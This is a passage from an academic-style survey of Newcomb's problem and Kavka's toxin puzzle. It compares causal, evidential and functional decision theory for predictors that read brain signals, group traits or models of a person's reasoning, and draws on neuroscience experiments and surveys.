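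The money is harder to win than it first appears, because if you plan to change your mind in the morning, you do not intend at midnight to drink the toxin. At most, Kavka says, you intend to intend to drink it. The contract also forbids you to create outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or to have a hypnotist implant the intention.

Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it, and you know you will have none when the time comes. So you can't form the intention just to get the money, any more than you can make yourself believe something for money. A later paper by Simon Burgess, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, finds the same gap between reasons to intend and reasons to act in Newcomb's problem.

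Kavka's toxin puzzle leaves out one feature of the laboratory case, evidence that the readings match people's final choices. In his story, you hope that previous winners drank the toxin and previous losers didn't, because then drinking would be evidence that you had won the money. But your nephew, a private investigator, finds either that you are the first person to get the offer or that past winners drank less often than past losers. An evidential decision theorist then has no more reason to drink than a causal one. If a scanner reads intentions but has no record of matching final choices, you face a toxin puzzle, and on both theories you should change your mind after the reading if you can.

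Bluffing can work when the scanner makes mistakes. Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's perfect scanner with a lie detector that tests whether a person is telling the truth about her intention. He estimates that current methods correctly classify between 70 and 80 percent of both true and false statements. At 75 percent, a person who falsely said that she intended to drink would win a quarter of the time, for an expected $250,000 and no illness. Sincerely intending to drink would raise her expected winnings to $750,000, so she would still want to have that intention.

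### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the reading. In the first stage, the predictor has not yet collected the information it will use, so you can still influence whether it puts the million in the box. Burgess advises you to commit to one-boxing at this stage. In the second stage, the predictor has the information, and the evidence you then have supports taking both boxes.

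For the noon scanner, this advice follows directly from the table, but it is open to Kavka's objection. If you know while committing to one box that you will take both once the scan is over, it is doubtful that you have committed to anything. The people who could average $901,000 are those who sincerely resolve to take one box and later change their minds for a reason they did not foresee. The same problem makes it hard to plan the last-minute switch that Mackie recommended against a psychologist who can be fooled.

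Burgess needs a gap between the scanned brain state and the decision, so that the decision can depart from the scan. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, also objects that a reliable predictor would foresee the departure. He compares Burgess's chooser to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death already has an appointment with him. The objection is fair if the predictor is nearly infallible. At R = 0.9, some people are one-boxers when scanned but then take both, and a causal decision theorist need not claim to be one of them. She need only point out that she gains $1,000 by taking both, whether or not the staff foresaw it.

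Sjölander gives a way to measure how much is at stake in the first stage. His diagram of Newcomb's problem has an arrow to the prediction from the decision theory you follow, but none from your act. Your theory might affect your eye movements, body language or neural activity, and the predictor might measure those. He asks how much money people would make on average if one theory could be imposed on all of them beforehand. EDT does better than CDT if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than the small prize divided by the large one.

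With the laboratory's payoffs, that ratio is 0.001. If all the scanner's accuracy comes from detecting which theory you follow, the switch raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and evidential decision theorists average $799,000 more than causal decision theorists. If the staff predict only from your age and education, which your theory doesn't affect, causal decision theorists average $1,000 more. You can use these figures to decide which theory to teach somebody before she enters the scanner, but they don't settle what she should take afterwards, because by then changing her theory can't affect the prediction.

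### Whether you had already decided

All of this assumes that you make the decision that counts after the reading, which some one-boxers deny. Spohn, who had defended two-boxing since 1976, came to think that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He agrees that your act has no influence on the prediction. To explain why the two match so well, he suggests that your decision causes both, and that you made it before the predictor examined you. If so, the decision influences the prediction in the ordinary forward direction, and CDT recommends deciding to take one box.

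He illustrates the difference with a new version of the smoking case, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. If a gene causes both the desire and the cancer, you have no reason to abstain. But if the desire itself causes the cancer, you would be better off without it, and a rational person would neither want to smoke nor do it.

The obvious objection is that visitors may first hear about the boxes after the scan. Spohn answers that you can be committed to something you have never thought about, just as you believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone raised the question. On this view, when you think about the boxes, you discover that you were a one-boxer all along. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. For this reason he thinks the toxin puzzle is the easier case, since the billionaire explicitly asks you to decide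 before midnight. Spohn counts you as decided only if you also refuse to reconsider, so a person who has decided drinks the toxin the next day without further thought.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a decision as a process extended over time. They compare it to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, yet instructors insist on the follow-through because a golfer who doesn't intend to finish the swing won't strike the ball properly. They imagine a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons that the ball is already in flight, well hit or badly hit, so she can spare her shoulder by stopping there. She hits one bad shot after another. They argue that being examined and later taking one box are likewise parts of a single act, unified by the coherence of a rational person's beliefs and aims.

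Neal objects to both accounts because people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach a different conclusion. Spohn, who changed his mind after decades as a two-boxer, is a good example. If a scanner had read him in 1980 and he had chosen in 2012, it would have been odd to say he had been committed to one box all along.

Viger and colleagues could accept that example, because they allow that a player may change her mind several times before choosing and assume only that the predictor can detect signs of her final choice. But then the scanner detects conditions that lead to the decision, so the diagram has a common-cause structure, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. They resist that conclusion by denying that a one-boxer would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. In their view, a coherent person who took both would have been a different sort of person at the interview, and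 the box would have been empty.

The golf example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The golfer hits badly because she plans to stop before the club reaches the ball, and the plan spoils the first half of the swing. Under CDT, she should drop the plan. If she swung intending to follow through, and shoulder pain made her stop after contact, stopping wouldn't harm the shot. Like the toxin puzzle, the example gives a good reason to be a person who follows through, but it doesn't show that following through improves anything once the reading is over.

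Functional decision theorists want to keep the link between disposition and act without claiming that you decided early. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) draws a diagram in which the agent's disposition causes both the act and the prediction, and the predictor may use a brain scanner. When a CDT agent considers an option, she cuts the arrow from her disposition to her act and leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent replaces the disposition in the diagram with her decision procedure, and considers what would follow from each answer the procedure could give. At an accuracy of 99 percent, she expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. She would probably still take one box after the noon scan, at least if her intention at noon came from the same reasoning she repeats at one o'clock.

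### What brain readers have detected

Benjamin Libet started the experimental study of when decisions happen in the 1980s. He used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to study the readiness potential. This is a slow build-up of negative voltage before a voluntary movement. Maoz et al. (2019) describe later studies that found brain activity related to a decision hundreds of milliseconds, and sometimes seconds, before people reported having consciously decided.

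The longest lead times come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), people chose freely between two buttons and then reported when they had decided. They reported making nearly nine in ten decisions in the last second before the movement. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review, reports that a program trained on the scans could predict which button a person would press up to 7 seconds before the reported decision, with 55 to 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Soon and colleagues give a figure of up to 10 seconds, which allows for the delay between brain activity and blood flow. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues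 (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner, looking at the area at the front of the brain where the predictive activity had first appeared.

An accuracy of 60 percent is poor by the standards of the thought experiment, but it is well above EDT's threshold. Caution is still needed because nothing depended on which button the participants pressed, and a person with a million dollars at stake would presumably decide differently. It was also unclear whether the early activity was a decision or only a leaning towards one. In a press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, the researchers said they still had to find out whether a person could reverse a decision that the brain had prepared in this way. If people can, the activity is an earlier state that influences the choice, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

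Schultze-Kraft and colleagues studied reversal directly in 2016, using a game that *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes. A green light came on, and after about two seconds participants could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before the red stop light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used EEG recordings from this phase to train a program to recognise the readiness potential. In the next phase, the program turned on the red light whenever it detected that a person was about to move.

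People could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, provided the red light came on at least 200 milliseconds before the foot would have moved. If the light came later, they moved anyway. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier experiment that put this point of no return at 130 milliseconds. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of work that includes the button game, says the point probably varies from one attempt to the next. It warns against letting such a system trigger anything critical, since the person would lose the chance to reconsider. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports trials in which people stopped even after they had begun to change the pressure of their hand on a sensor.

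These results put a limit on pure output reading. A device that acts on a signal in the last fifth of a second reads a decision you can no longer take back, like the robot hand. A device that acts on the start of the readiness potential reads something you can still cancel, though you probably can't hide that signal. *Suppress Me if You Can* found no evidence that any participant could suppress the readiness potential and still move, even though participants saw its size after each movement and tried to make it as small as possible.

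Researchers have also tried to predict choices in Newcomb's problem itself without scanning brains. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, they recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while reading the explanation of the task and while deciding. They correctly predicted 73 percent of the decisions from these movements before the participants made them. If that rate held for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, EDT would value one-boxing at $730,000 and two-boxing at $271,000. This result is more relevant than predictions about buttons because the participants were deciding about the boxes. Hesitant movements during the explanation also plausibly suggest that the decision is still open.

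### Slezak's EEG predictor

Slezak wants to build the predictor from the readiness potential. He says that EEG shows activity about 400 milliseconds before a person consciously decides, and that it would be trivial to connect the electrodes to a computer that fills the box or leaves it empty in that interval. The subject would experience making a choice after the machine had already acted on it. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), Slezak again proposes an experiment that he considers easy to carry out.

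The engineering is harder than he suggests. The program in the button game detected whether and when a person was about to move, but not what she had chosen. If a readiness potential precedes both choices, the computer can't use it to decide whether to fill the box. The designers could get around this by having people press a button to take both boxes and keep still to take one. But researchers usually find the readiness potential by looking back from movements that took place, and a signal that reliably precedes movement may also appear when no movement follows. The electrodes might also detect little in people who think hard about whether to give up $1,000. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments, including one by Maoz et al., which suggest that the readiness potential seen before arbitrary choices is absent before more deliberate ones.

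Neal's objection would apply even if the device worked perfectly. He calls it "ridiculous" to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. In that time you might cancel a movement, but you couldn't work through the argument for taking two boxes and be persuaded by it. Any serious thinking has to happen before the signal appears, when it can still affect what the machine does. A causal decision theorist would therefore decide to take one box before sitting down, and so would an evidential decision theorist.

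Slezak might not be troubled by this, since he doesn't think the problem has a right answer. He regards it as a cognitive illusion, related to the liar paradox, in which you try to choose the opposite of whatever the predictor expects while the predictor expects whatever you choose. But the payoffs don't give you that aim. Whether the staff expect you to take one box or both, you do better by taking both, which surprises them only in the first case. A two-boxer wants the same thing in either case, so she isn't caught in a contradiction, though her reasoning may be wrong in some other way.

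To produce a Newcomb problem, Slezak's device would have to take its reading minutes or hours before the choice and still be accurate after people had thought it over. The brain activity that precedes a movement won't last that long. The device would need to detect something more lasting, such as a trait that makes a person likely to end up taking one box, or a pattern of reasoning that she will go through again in front of the boxes.

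## When the reader knows only your traits

A laboratory can scan your brain and still learn nothing about how you think. Suppose the staff use the scan only to measure your brain's volume. They also note your height, your birthplace and whether you have taken a philosophy course. To predict your choice, they look up what other people with the same traits chose. The traits needn't influence the choice. Neal points out that height might help the staff predict it only because height is a sign of sex, and men and women might choose differently.

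This case is the closest to the smoking lesion. Something in your past links the prediction to your choice, and nothing in the laboratory represents your reasoning. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, unless the people in the records reason so much like you that their choices amount to earlier runs of your decision procedure. EDT still recommends taking one box if your choice is evidence about the contents.

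### From group records to predictions

To build this predictor, the staff pick traits that divide people into groups. Four yes-or-no traits give 16 groups. The staff then sample the population their visitors come from and count the people in each group.

Next they need to know how often each group takes one box. Asking people isn't good enough, because they may choose differently when the money is real. Neal proposes putting a sample of people in front of real boxes and convincing them that the predictions are, say, 70 percent accurate, even though the staff can't yet predict anything. This takes some deceit, such as bribing people to pose as earlier visitors. If the sample's choices would support only 65 percent accuracy, the staff start again with new people and a lower claim. They repeat this until they can achieve the accuracy they announce, and from then on they can tell visitors the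 truth.

Finally, they decide how often to predict one-boxing in each group. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of visitors belong to group A, where 5 percent take one box, and 20 percent belong to group B, where 55 percent do. If the staff always predict the majority choice, they correctly predict 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, they fill the box for everyone in group B and for a random 13.9 percent of group A. They then correctly predict 77 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

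A small difference between groups is enough to exceed EDT's threshold of 0.5005. If 51 percent of one half of the population and 49 percent of the other half take one box, predicting by group is right 51 percent of the time for both choices. Neal thinks it almost certain that biographical facts and crude brain measurements would predict choices substantially more accurately than the threshold requires, because groups differ in so many other kinds of behaviour. High accuracy is also possible when nearly everyone makes the same choice. If a tenth of visitors belong to a group in which 40 percent one-box, and nobody outside the group does, the staff can correctly predict the choices of 94 percent of one-boxers and 94 percent of two-boxers.

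Surveys show that groups differ in what they say they would take. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks down philosophers' answers by field, 21 percent of decision theorists favoured one box and 73 percent favoured both. Among specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy, 41 percent favoured one box and 29 percent favoured both, though only 17 answered. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports a 2012 survey of the internet forum Less Wrong, in which 61 percent chose one box and 7 percent chose both. Suppose a laboratory drew half its visitors from decision theorists and half from forum members, leaving out people with no view, and everyone chose as they had answered. If the staff predicted each visitor's choice from their group alone, they would be right about roughly 80 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers.

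There is less evidence that ordinary demographic facts predict choices made for money. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) told participants that an AI system had predicted which of two boxes they would take. Exploratory analyses found no association between sociodemographic variables and choice, though people who knew more about AI, or were more willing to take risks, took one box more often. With a few hundred participants, the study could easily have missed differences of a few percentage points, which would be enough to exceed the threshold. But the result is a reason to doubt that a laboratory could reach 0.9 using age and birthplace alone.

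### What you know about yourself

Decision theorists and forum members would make poor visitors, because they know what their own group thinks. They would be like the philosophy student who could work out that her box was empty. The same applies to members of groups A and B. If you know which group you are in and how often the staff fill the box for that group, you learn nothing more about the contents from your choice, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

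If you don't know your group, your choice is evidence about it. You probably know your height, but you may not know your brain volume or which variant of a gene you carry. Of every 150 one-boxers, 110 come from group B, so if you take one box, there is a 73 percent chance that you are in group B. The chance that the staff are right about you then works out to 77 percent, the same as their accuracy for visitors in general.

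In an intermediate case, you know your group but not how other people in it choose. Neal works out what you should believe in this case, using an accuracy of 0.7. You start by treating every possible one-boxing rate in each group as equally likely, then discard the combinations of rates that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible. You then treat your own choice as a sample of one from your group. If you take one box, it becomes more likely that your group contains many one-boxers, and so that the staff predicted one-boxing for you. With two equally large groups, the chance that the staff are right about you is exactly 0.70 for either choice.

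You also know things about yourself that the staff don't, such as whether you developed a headache while deliberating. Neal adds one such private trait to the case with two equal groups. The results are the same, to within rounding, whichever choice you make.

| Share of visitors who have your private trait | Chance that the staff are right about you |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.700 |
| 60 percent | 0.725 |
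| 40 percent | 0.662 |
| 80 percent | 0.735 |
| 20 percent | 0.562 |

The more visitors share your private trait, the more the staff's records describe people like you. The estimate returns to 0.70 if you don't know how common the trait is and have no reason to think it more or less common than its absence.

Strictly, these shifts violate Neal's condition that nothing you know should change your estimate of the accuracy. But EDT and CDT still disagree in every case he tabulates. At an accuracy of 0.562, EDT values one-boxing at $562,000 and two-boxing at $439,000. In his most lopsided example, you begin with strong beliefs about how each group chooses. The staff then have a 0.769 chance of being right about you if you take one box but only 0.287 if you take both. EDT still values one-boxing more, at $769,000 against $714,000 for two-boxing.

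The disagreement disappears only if you become almost sure that the records reveal nothing about you. You might believe that your unusual religious upbringing makes you think differently from everyone else, or that nobody else in your group has thought of your argument for two boxes. Neal regards such private knowledge as the biggest threat to a real Newcomb problem of this kind. The staff could reduce the threat by keeping their categories secret, or by making them so narrow that your seemingly unusual traits are common among the people in your category. But a real visitor knows thousands of things about herself, and nobody has tested how much they would change her estimate.

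### Who ends up richer

The records of groups A and B show why the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument has not settled the dispute. These are the average winnings when the staff correctly predict 77 percent of each kind of chooser.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| All visitors | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better within each group but much worse overall, because most one-boxers come from the group whose boxes are full. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An evidential decision theorist who doesn't know her group looks at the bottom row, since her choice is evidence about which group she is in. A causal decision theorist looks at the other two rows, since taking one box won't move her from group A to group B.

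Sjölander complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. In his notation, EDT compares the average winnings of people who actually one-box with those of people who two-box. CDT compares what the whole population would average if everyone had to one-box with what it would average if everyone had to two-box. The boxes are already set, and about 31 percent of visitors have a full one, so the population would average about $311,000 by one-boxing and $312,000 by two-boxing.

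A two-boxer can still wish she had turned out to be a one-boxer. The decision theorist James Joyce distinguishes an act's value as news from its value as a choice. Suppose you wake up after choosing and can't remember what you took. You should hope that you took one box, because you would then probably be rich. Joyce accepts that this would be good news, and thinks it explains why people feel torn, but denies that it is a reason to take one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports an experiment in which two-boxers without philosophical training did not draw this distinction, so although it may justify two-boxing, it probably isn't why most people take both boxes.

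When the predictor tracks the decision itself, one-boxers have a better answer to the complaint that the game punishes rational people. A commenter on the Less Wrong post about theists and undergraduates argues that Newcomb's problem is fair because the reward depends on what you decide and not on how you reach the decision. This argument fits a predictor that reliably follows your reasoning to its conclusion, but not the staff who sort people into groups A and B, since a person in group A who decides to take one box finds it empty 86 percent of the time.

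### The tickle defence and its limits

A defender of EDT can avoid some of these conflicts with the tickle defence, which the philosophers Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed state in general terms. If a common cause affects your choice only through your beliefs and desires, and you know what those are, then your choice gives you no further evidence about the cause. Suppose people with large brains two-box more often only because they have a stronger craving for money they can see. EDT then recommends that a visitor who notices that craving take both boxes.

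Ahmed, who defends EDT, accepts that this also makes the case useless for testing the theory. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to someone who can feel the tickle. A case can test them only if the cause works by a route that the chooser can't observe in herself before she decides.

Neal proposes a lesion that affects which decision rule people use. In his case, everyone wants to smoke but wants to avoid cancer much more. Everyone also knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Interviews reveal no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a rule such as CDT, under which they should smoke, and also tends to give them cancer. Since everyone has the same craving, you can't use yours to tell whether you have the lesion before you choose.

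Ahmed and Eells both considered this route and rejected it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also have to cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, which a decision rule can't explain because EDT and CDT recommend the same choice for them. Neal answers by stipulating that everyone knows about the correlation. Eells argued that rational people with the same beliefs and desires would all use the same rule. But careful people have disagreed for decades about which rule to use in Newcomb's problem, and at least one side must be wrong.

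Neal thinks you should still smoke. He asks you to imagine noticing that people you consider rational get cancer more often than people you consider irrational, perhaps because one gene affects both reasoning and health. You would hardly try to protect yourself by making a decision you thought was irrational. He concedes that it is less clear here than in the ordinary lesion case that non-smokers "could have done better", because most of them lack the lesion that would have led them to reason as smokers do.

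An evidential decision theorist can reply that the two lesion cases differ. In the ordinary case, abstaining gives Susan no further evidence about her health once she has noticed her craving. In Neal's version, abstaining remains evidence of good health until the moment she acts. It also passes Price and Liu's test, which it doesn't in the ordinary case, because people who abstain for the sake of their health do stay healthier. If you think Susan should smoke because smoking doesn't cause cancer, you should reach the same verdict in both cases, but you needn't if your reason is that she has already learned the bad news from her craving.

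### One prediction for everybody

In Neal's next case, the staff estimate what share of a whole population would take one box, instead of predicting each visitor's choice. If the share is more than half, they fill the box for every visitor. Otherwise they leave it empty for everyone. You know the share is either 80 or 20 percent, but not which.

Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and you consider yourself a typical one. Before choosing, you think the two shares are equally likely. If you take one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

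0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if you take both, there is an 80 percent chance that two-boxers are the majority and the box is empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, even though nobody has examined you. CDT recommends taking both boxes.

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument seems to fail here, because either everyone in Toronto finds the million or nobody does. Either way, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because both treat their own choice as evidence of what their neighbours do.

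The argument returns if many cities take part. Suppose all the cities are the same size, and one-boxers make up 80 percent of people in half of them and 20 percent in the other half. Then 80 percent of all one-boxers live in cities where the boxes are full, compared with 20 percent of two-boxers. One-boxers are again much richer on average, though in every city they are $1,000 poorer than the two-boxers who live there. So the impersonal case has the same structure as groups A and B. It makes the causal argument more vivid, because your choice obviously doesn't change people's opinions in Toronto, but someone who wasn't persuaded by the groups has no new reason to take both boxes.

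### Paying to learn your trait

The philosopher John Pollock tried to show that you should take both boxes even when you don't know your trait. In his story, the staff predict from a gene with two variants, and fill the box only for people with the one-box variant. You can then learn which variant you have for $500. You would know from the result whether the box is full, but Pollock argues that you should take both boxes either way, so you should save the $500 and take both now. Neal adds that the offer must be a rare stroke of luck, because widespread testing would change the choices on which the staff base their predictions.

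EDT's advice depends on what paying for the test would reveal about you. Suppose the laboratory's accuracy is 0.9, and people who pay are as likely to have the one-box variant as people who take one box. Paying and then taking both boxes is worth $900,500, $500 more than one-boxing without a test, so EDT recommends paying. Neal finds this advice clearly irrational in the corresponding smoking case, since you would be buying information that can't change what you do next.

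If paying reveals nothing about you and the two variants are equally common, taking the test is worth only $501,000 before its cost. EDT then recommends refusing the test, even if it is free, and taking one box, which is worth $900,000. Pollock gives $501,000 as the average winnings of a rational two-boxer when the variants are equally common, and uses it to answer "Why ain'cha rich?". But if two-boxers find the box full half the time, taking both isn't evidence that the box is empty, so Neal rightly objects that Pollock is no longer discussing Newcomb's problem.

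Ahmed replies that you face different problems before and after the test. Your choice is evidence about the box before the test but tells you nothing new afterwards, so you can consistently one-box before and two-box after. Anyone who insists that the two answers must match is already assuming that only the effects of an act matter. The reply is consistent, but it has a drawback. An evidential decision theorist who foresees that she would take both boxes whatever she learned must deny that this is a reason to take both now.

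Neal suspects that single-gene stories fail to persuade one-boxers partly because no real predictor would depend on one gene. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. Most Italians there are Catholic, eat spaghetti and have read *The Divine Comedy*. Most Norwegians there are Protestant, and all of them have read *Peer Gynt*. Only some of these differences affect how people reason about the boxes. The staff predict with 80 percent accuracy, but you don't know what information they use. It could be church membership, library loans or bowling scores.

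Neal argues that if you knew every causal connection between your background, your neighbours' choices and the staff's method, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the connections are, Neal concludes that you should also take both boxes when you don't know them. Ahmed could answer this as he answered Pollock, because the argument again moves from what you would do with full knowledge to what you should do without it. The town example is more useful for showing that a predictor can be accurate without being mysterious. Anyone who one-boxes because a good predictor seems to have a special influence on her choice would have to explain how a record of bowling scores could have that influence.

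### Experiments with pretended predictors

Neal thinks uncertainty about the causes leads some people to take one box. He draws on the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who tried a version of Newcomb's problem in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Forty participants answered several dozen questions, mostly about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. Participants read that 92 percent of the people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

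On these figures, EDT values one-boxing at 230 points and two-boxing at 62.5. Sixty-five percent of participants took one box, and the rest took both. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky looked back over the answers and found a simple rule that would have correctly identified 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. The rule would probably be less accurate on new people, because they chose and tested it on the same 40 participants. Only about a dollar was at stake, so participants had little reason to think hard or question the program's record.

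Shafir and Tversky explained the one-boxing as quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can. They had seen something similar in the prisoner's dilemmas. Only 3 percent of players cooperated when they knew their opponent had defected, and 16 percent when they knew he had cooperated, but 37 percent cooperated when they didn't know. This conflicts with the sure-thing principle, by which you should choose an option without knowing the facts if you would choose it whatever they are. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, a companion paper, suggests that people often have a different reason for choosing an option in each case, and no clear reason when they don't know which case they are in.

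The results show that uncertainty changes what people choose, but not that the change is a mistake. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box when you don't know the contents and both when you do. Some participants may also have believed that their choice could affect the box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies. A majority took one box in the first, but a majority took both in the second, which did more to rule out influence on the past. So some ordinary one-boxers may be reasoning causally from a false belief about what they can influence.

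Naito and Shirado offered a certain $1 and a possible $3, and gave participants no information about the predictor's accuracy. In their second study, 45 percent took one box when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, and 42 percent did after also chatting with it. Only 15 percent did when they thought a random generator had filled the box. No system actually made predictions. On average, participants thought the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates.

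Naito and Shirado conclude that the supposed prediction shifted people towards evidential reasoning. But when the possible prize is only three times the certain one, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the accuracy exceeds two thirds. At 62 percent, the average belief, the expected value under EDT is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing, so a person who held that belief and took one box was following neither EDT nor CDT.

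## When the reader models your reasoning

Suppose the staff use your scan to learn which considerations move you, how much weight you give each one, and what you do when two of them conflict. They then apply your way of reasoning to the boxes, on paper or in a computer program, and fill the opaque box if that reasoning leads to taking that box alone. Their model only has to reach your conclusion nine times in ten, so it needn't be a working copy of your brain.

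Your choice still has no effect on the contents, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. But a causal decision theorist will find this reader harder to dismiss than one that measures brain volume, because the staff have already reasoned through the problem the way you are about to.

### Two calculators and a scribe

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and somebody enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336, although neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, meaning the same rule for getting from inputs to outputs. This agreement doesn't require a common cause, such as designers who learned the same arithmetic. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

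Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Levinstein and Soares later wrote in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that such systems give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

Calculators can also match in ways that involve no subjunctive dependence. Suppose the one in Paris and the one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

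If a scribe beside the Paris calculator writes down whatever it displays, what she writes depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the sum, because she would have written something else if the calculator had given a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

The scribe is an output reader because she records a result that the calculator has reached. Staff who model your reasoning are like the distant calculator, and staff who look up your traits rely on something like a shared colour.

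| What the laboratory does | Counterpart | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects your finished decision, then fills the box | The scribe | One box | One box | One box |
| Works through your reasoning in advance | The distant calculator | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Looks up your traits | Calculators of the same colour | Both boxes | One box, if your choice is evidence about your traits | Both boxes |

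For a functional decision theorist, the first two rows differ only in how the staff get your answer. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified version of the theory, illustrates this with a predictor who runs a model of you before you choose, runs the same model again afterwards, and then looks at what you chose. If the model is good, all three methods give the same answer. It seems odd to take one box if the money depends on the third method but both boxes if it depends on the first.

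A causal decision theorist can accept that the three answers will probably match, but she would say they differ in whether you can still affect them. Leaving the $1,000 will get you the million if the staff have yet to look at your choice, but it gains you nothing if they have already filled the box from the model's answer.

### The calculation

An FDT agent treats the output of her decision procedure as changing both her own act and the conclusion of the staff's model. Her expected values are therefore the same as under EDT: $900,000 if the procedure outputs "one box" and $101,000 if it outputs "both boxes".

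Even if she is nearly certain, by the time she acts, that she will take one box and that it is full, she can still have a reason not to take the other box as well. To imagine taking both, she has to imagine her procedure reaching a different conclusion, and in that case the staff's model would probably have reached it too. She reasons this way without believing that a signal travels back from her choice to the box.

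Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea against the dominance argument. They say that imagining a different choice with the same prediction is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 when the sum is still 7336. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He says that when a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if you took one box, she imagines your decision procedure recommending one box while the boxes' contents stay the same. That is possible when R is 0.9, because the staff misread one visitor in ten.

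Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it. A cosmic ray might corrupt one calculator, but its display would still be good evidence of what the other one shows. For FDT, however, it matters where the accuracy comes from. Suppose the staff get a perfect model of some visitors, while other scans are too noisy and the staff fall back on traits. You don't know which kind of scan yours was. If *m* is the probability that they modelled you, changing your procedure's output changes the prediction with probability *m*, so one-boxing is worth more by

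*m* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In the table below, the laboratory's overall accuracy is always 0.9. The EDT column assumes that you don't know what your traits suggest.

| Visitors the staff model perfectly | Accuracy for the rest | Advantage of one-boxing under FDT | Advantage under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 50 percent | $799,000 | $799,000 |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | $499,000 | $799,000 |
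| 10 percent | 89 percent | $99,000 | $799,000 |
| None | 90 percent | −$1,000 | $799,000 |

With these payoffs, FDT therefore recommends taking one box whenever the chance that the prediction follows your reasoning is more than 1 in 1,000, even if the model is poor or rarely available.

### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky proposed a test in 2010 that seems to show, even to a causal decision theorist, that a predictor differs from a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat it. A CDT agent receives two offers. The first would bind her to take one box, taking effect before the prediction. The second would bind her not to smoke, taking effect before the cancer spreads.

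In the laboratory, she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the first offer. She should refuse the second even if it is free, because it would deprive her of a pleasure worth $1,000 and do nothing for her health. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision, even though CDT gives parallel advice about the final choice in each.

The test does show a difference, but CDT can explain it by the timing, as in Burgess's two stages. Binding herself before the scan changes what the scan will find, whereas no promise about smoking affects the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to act as though you had. They think a theory is discredited if, by its own standards, people should stop following it before their next problem. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess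 and Joyce, accept that consequence and see no contradiction in it.

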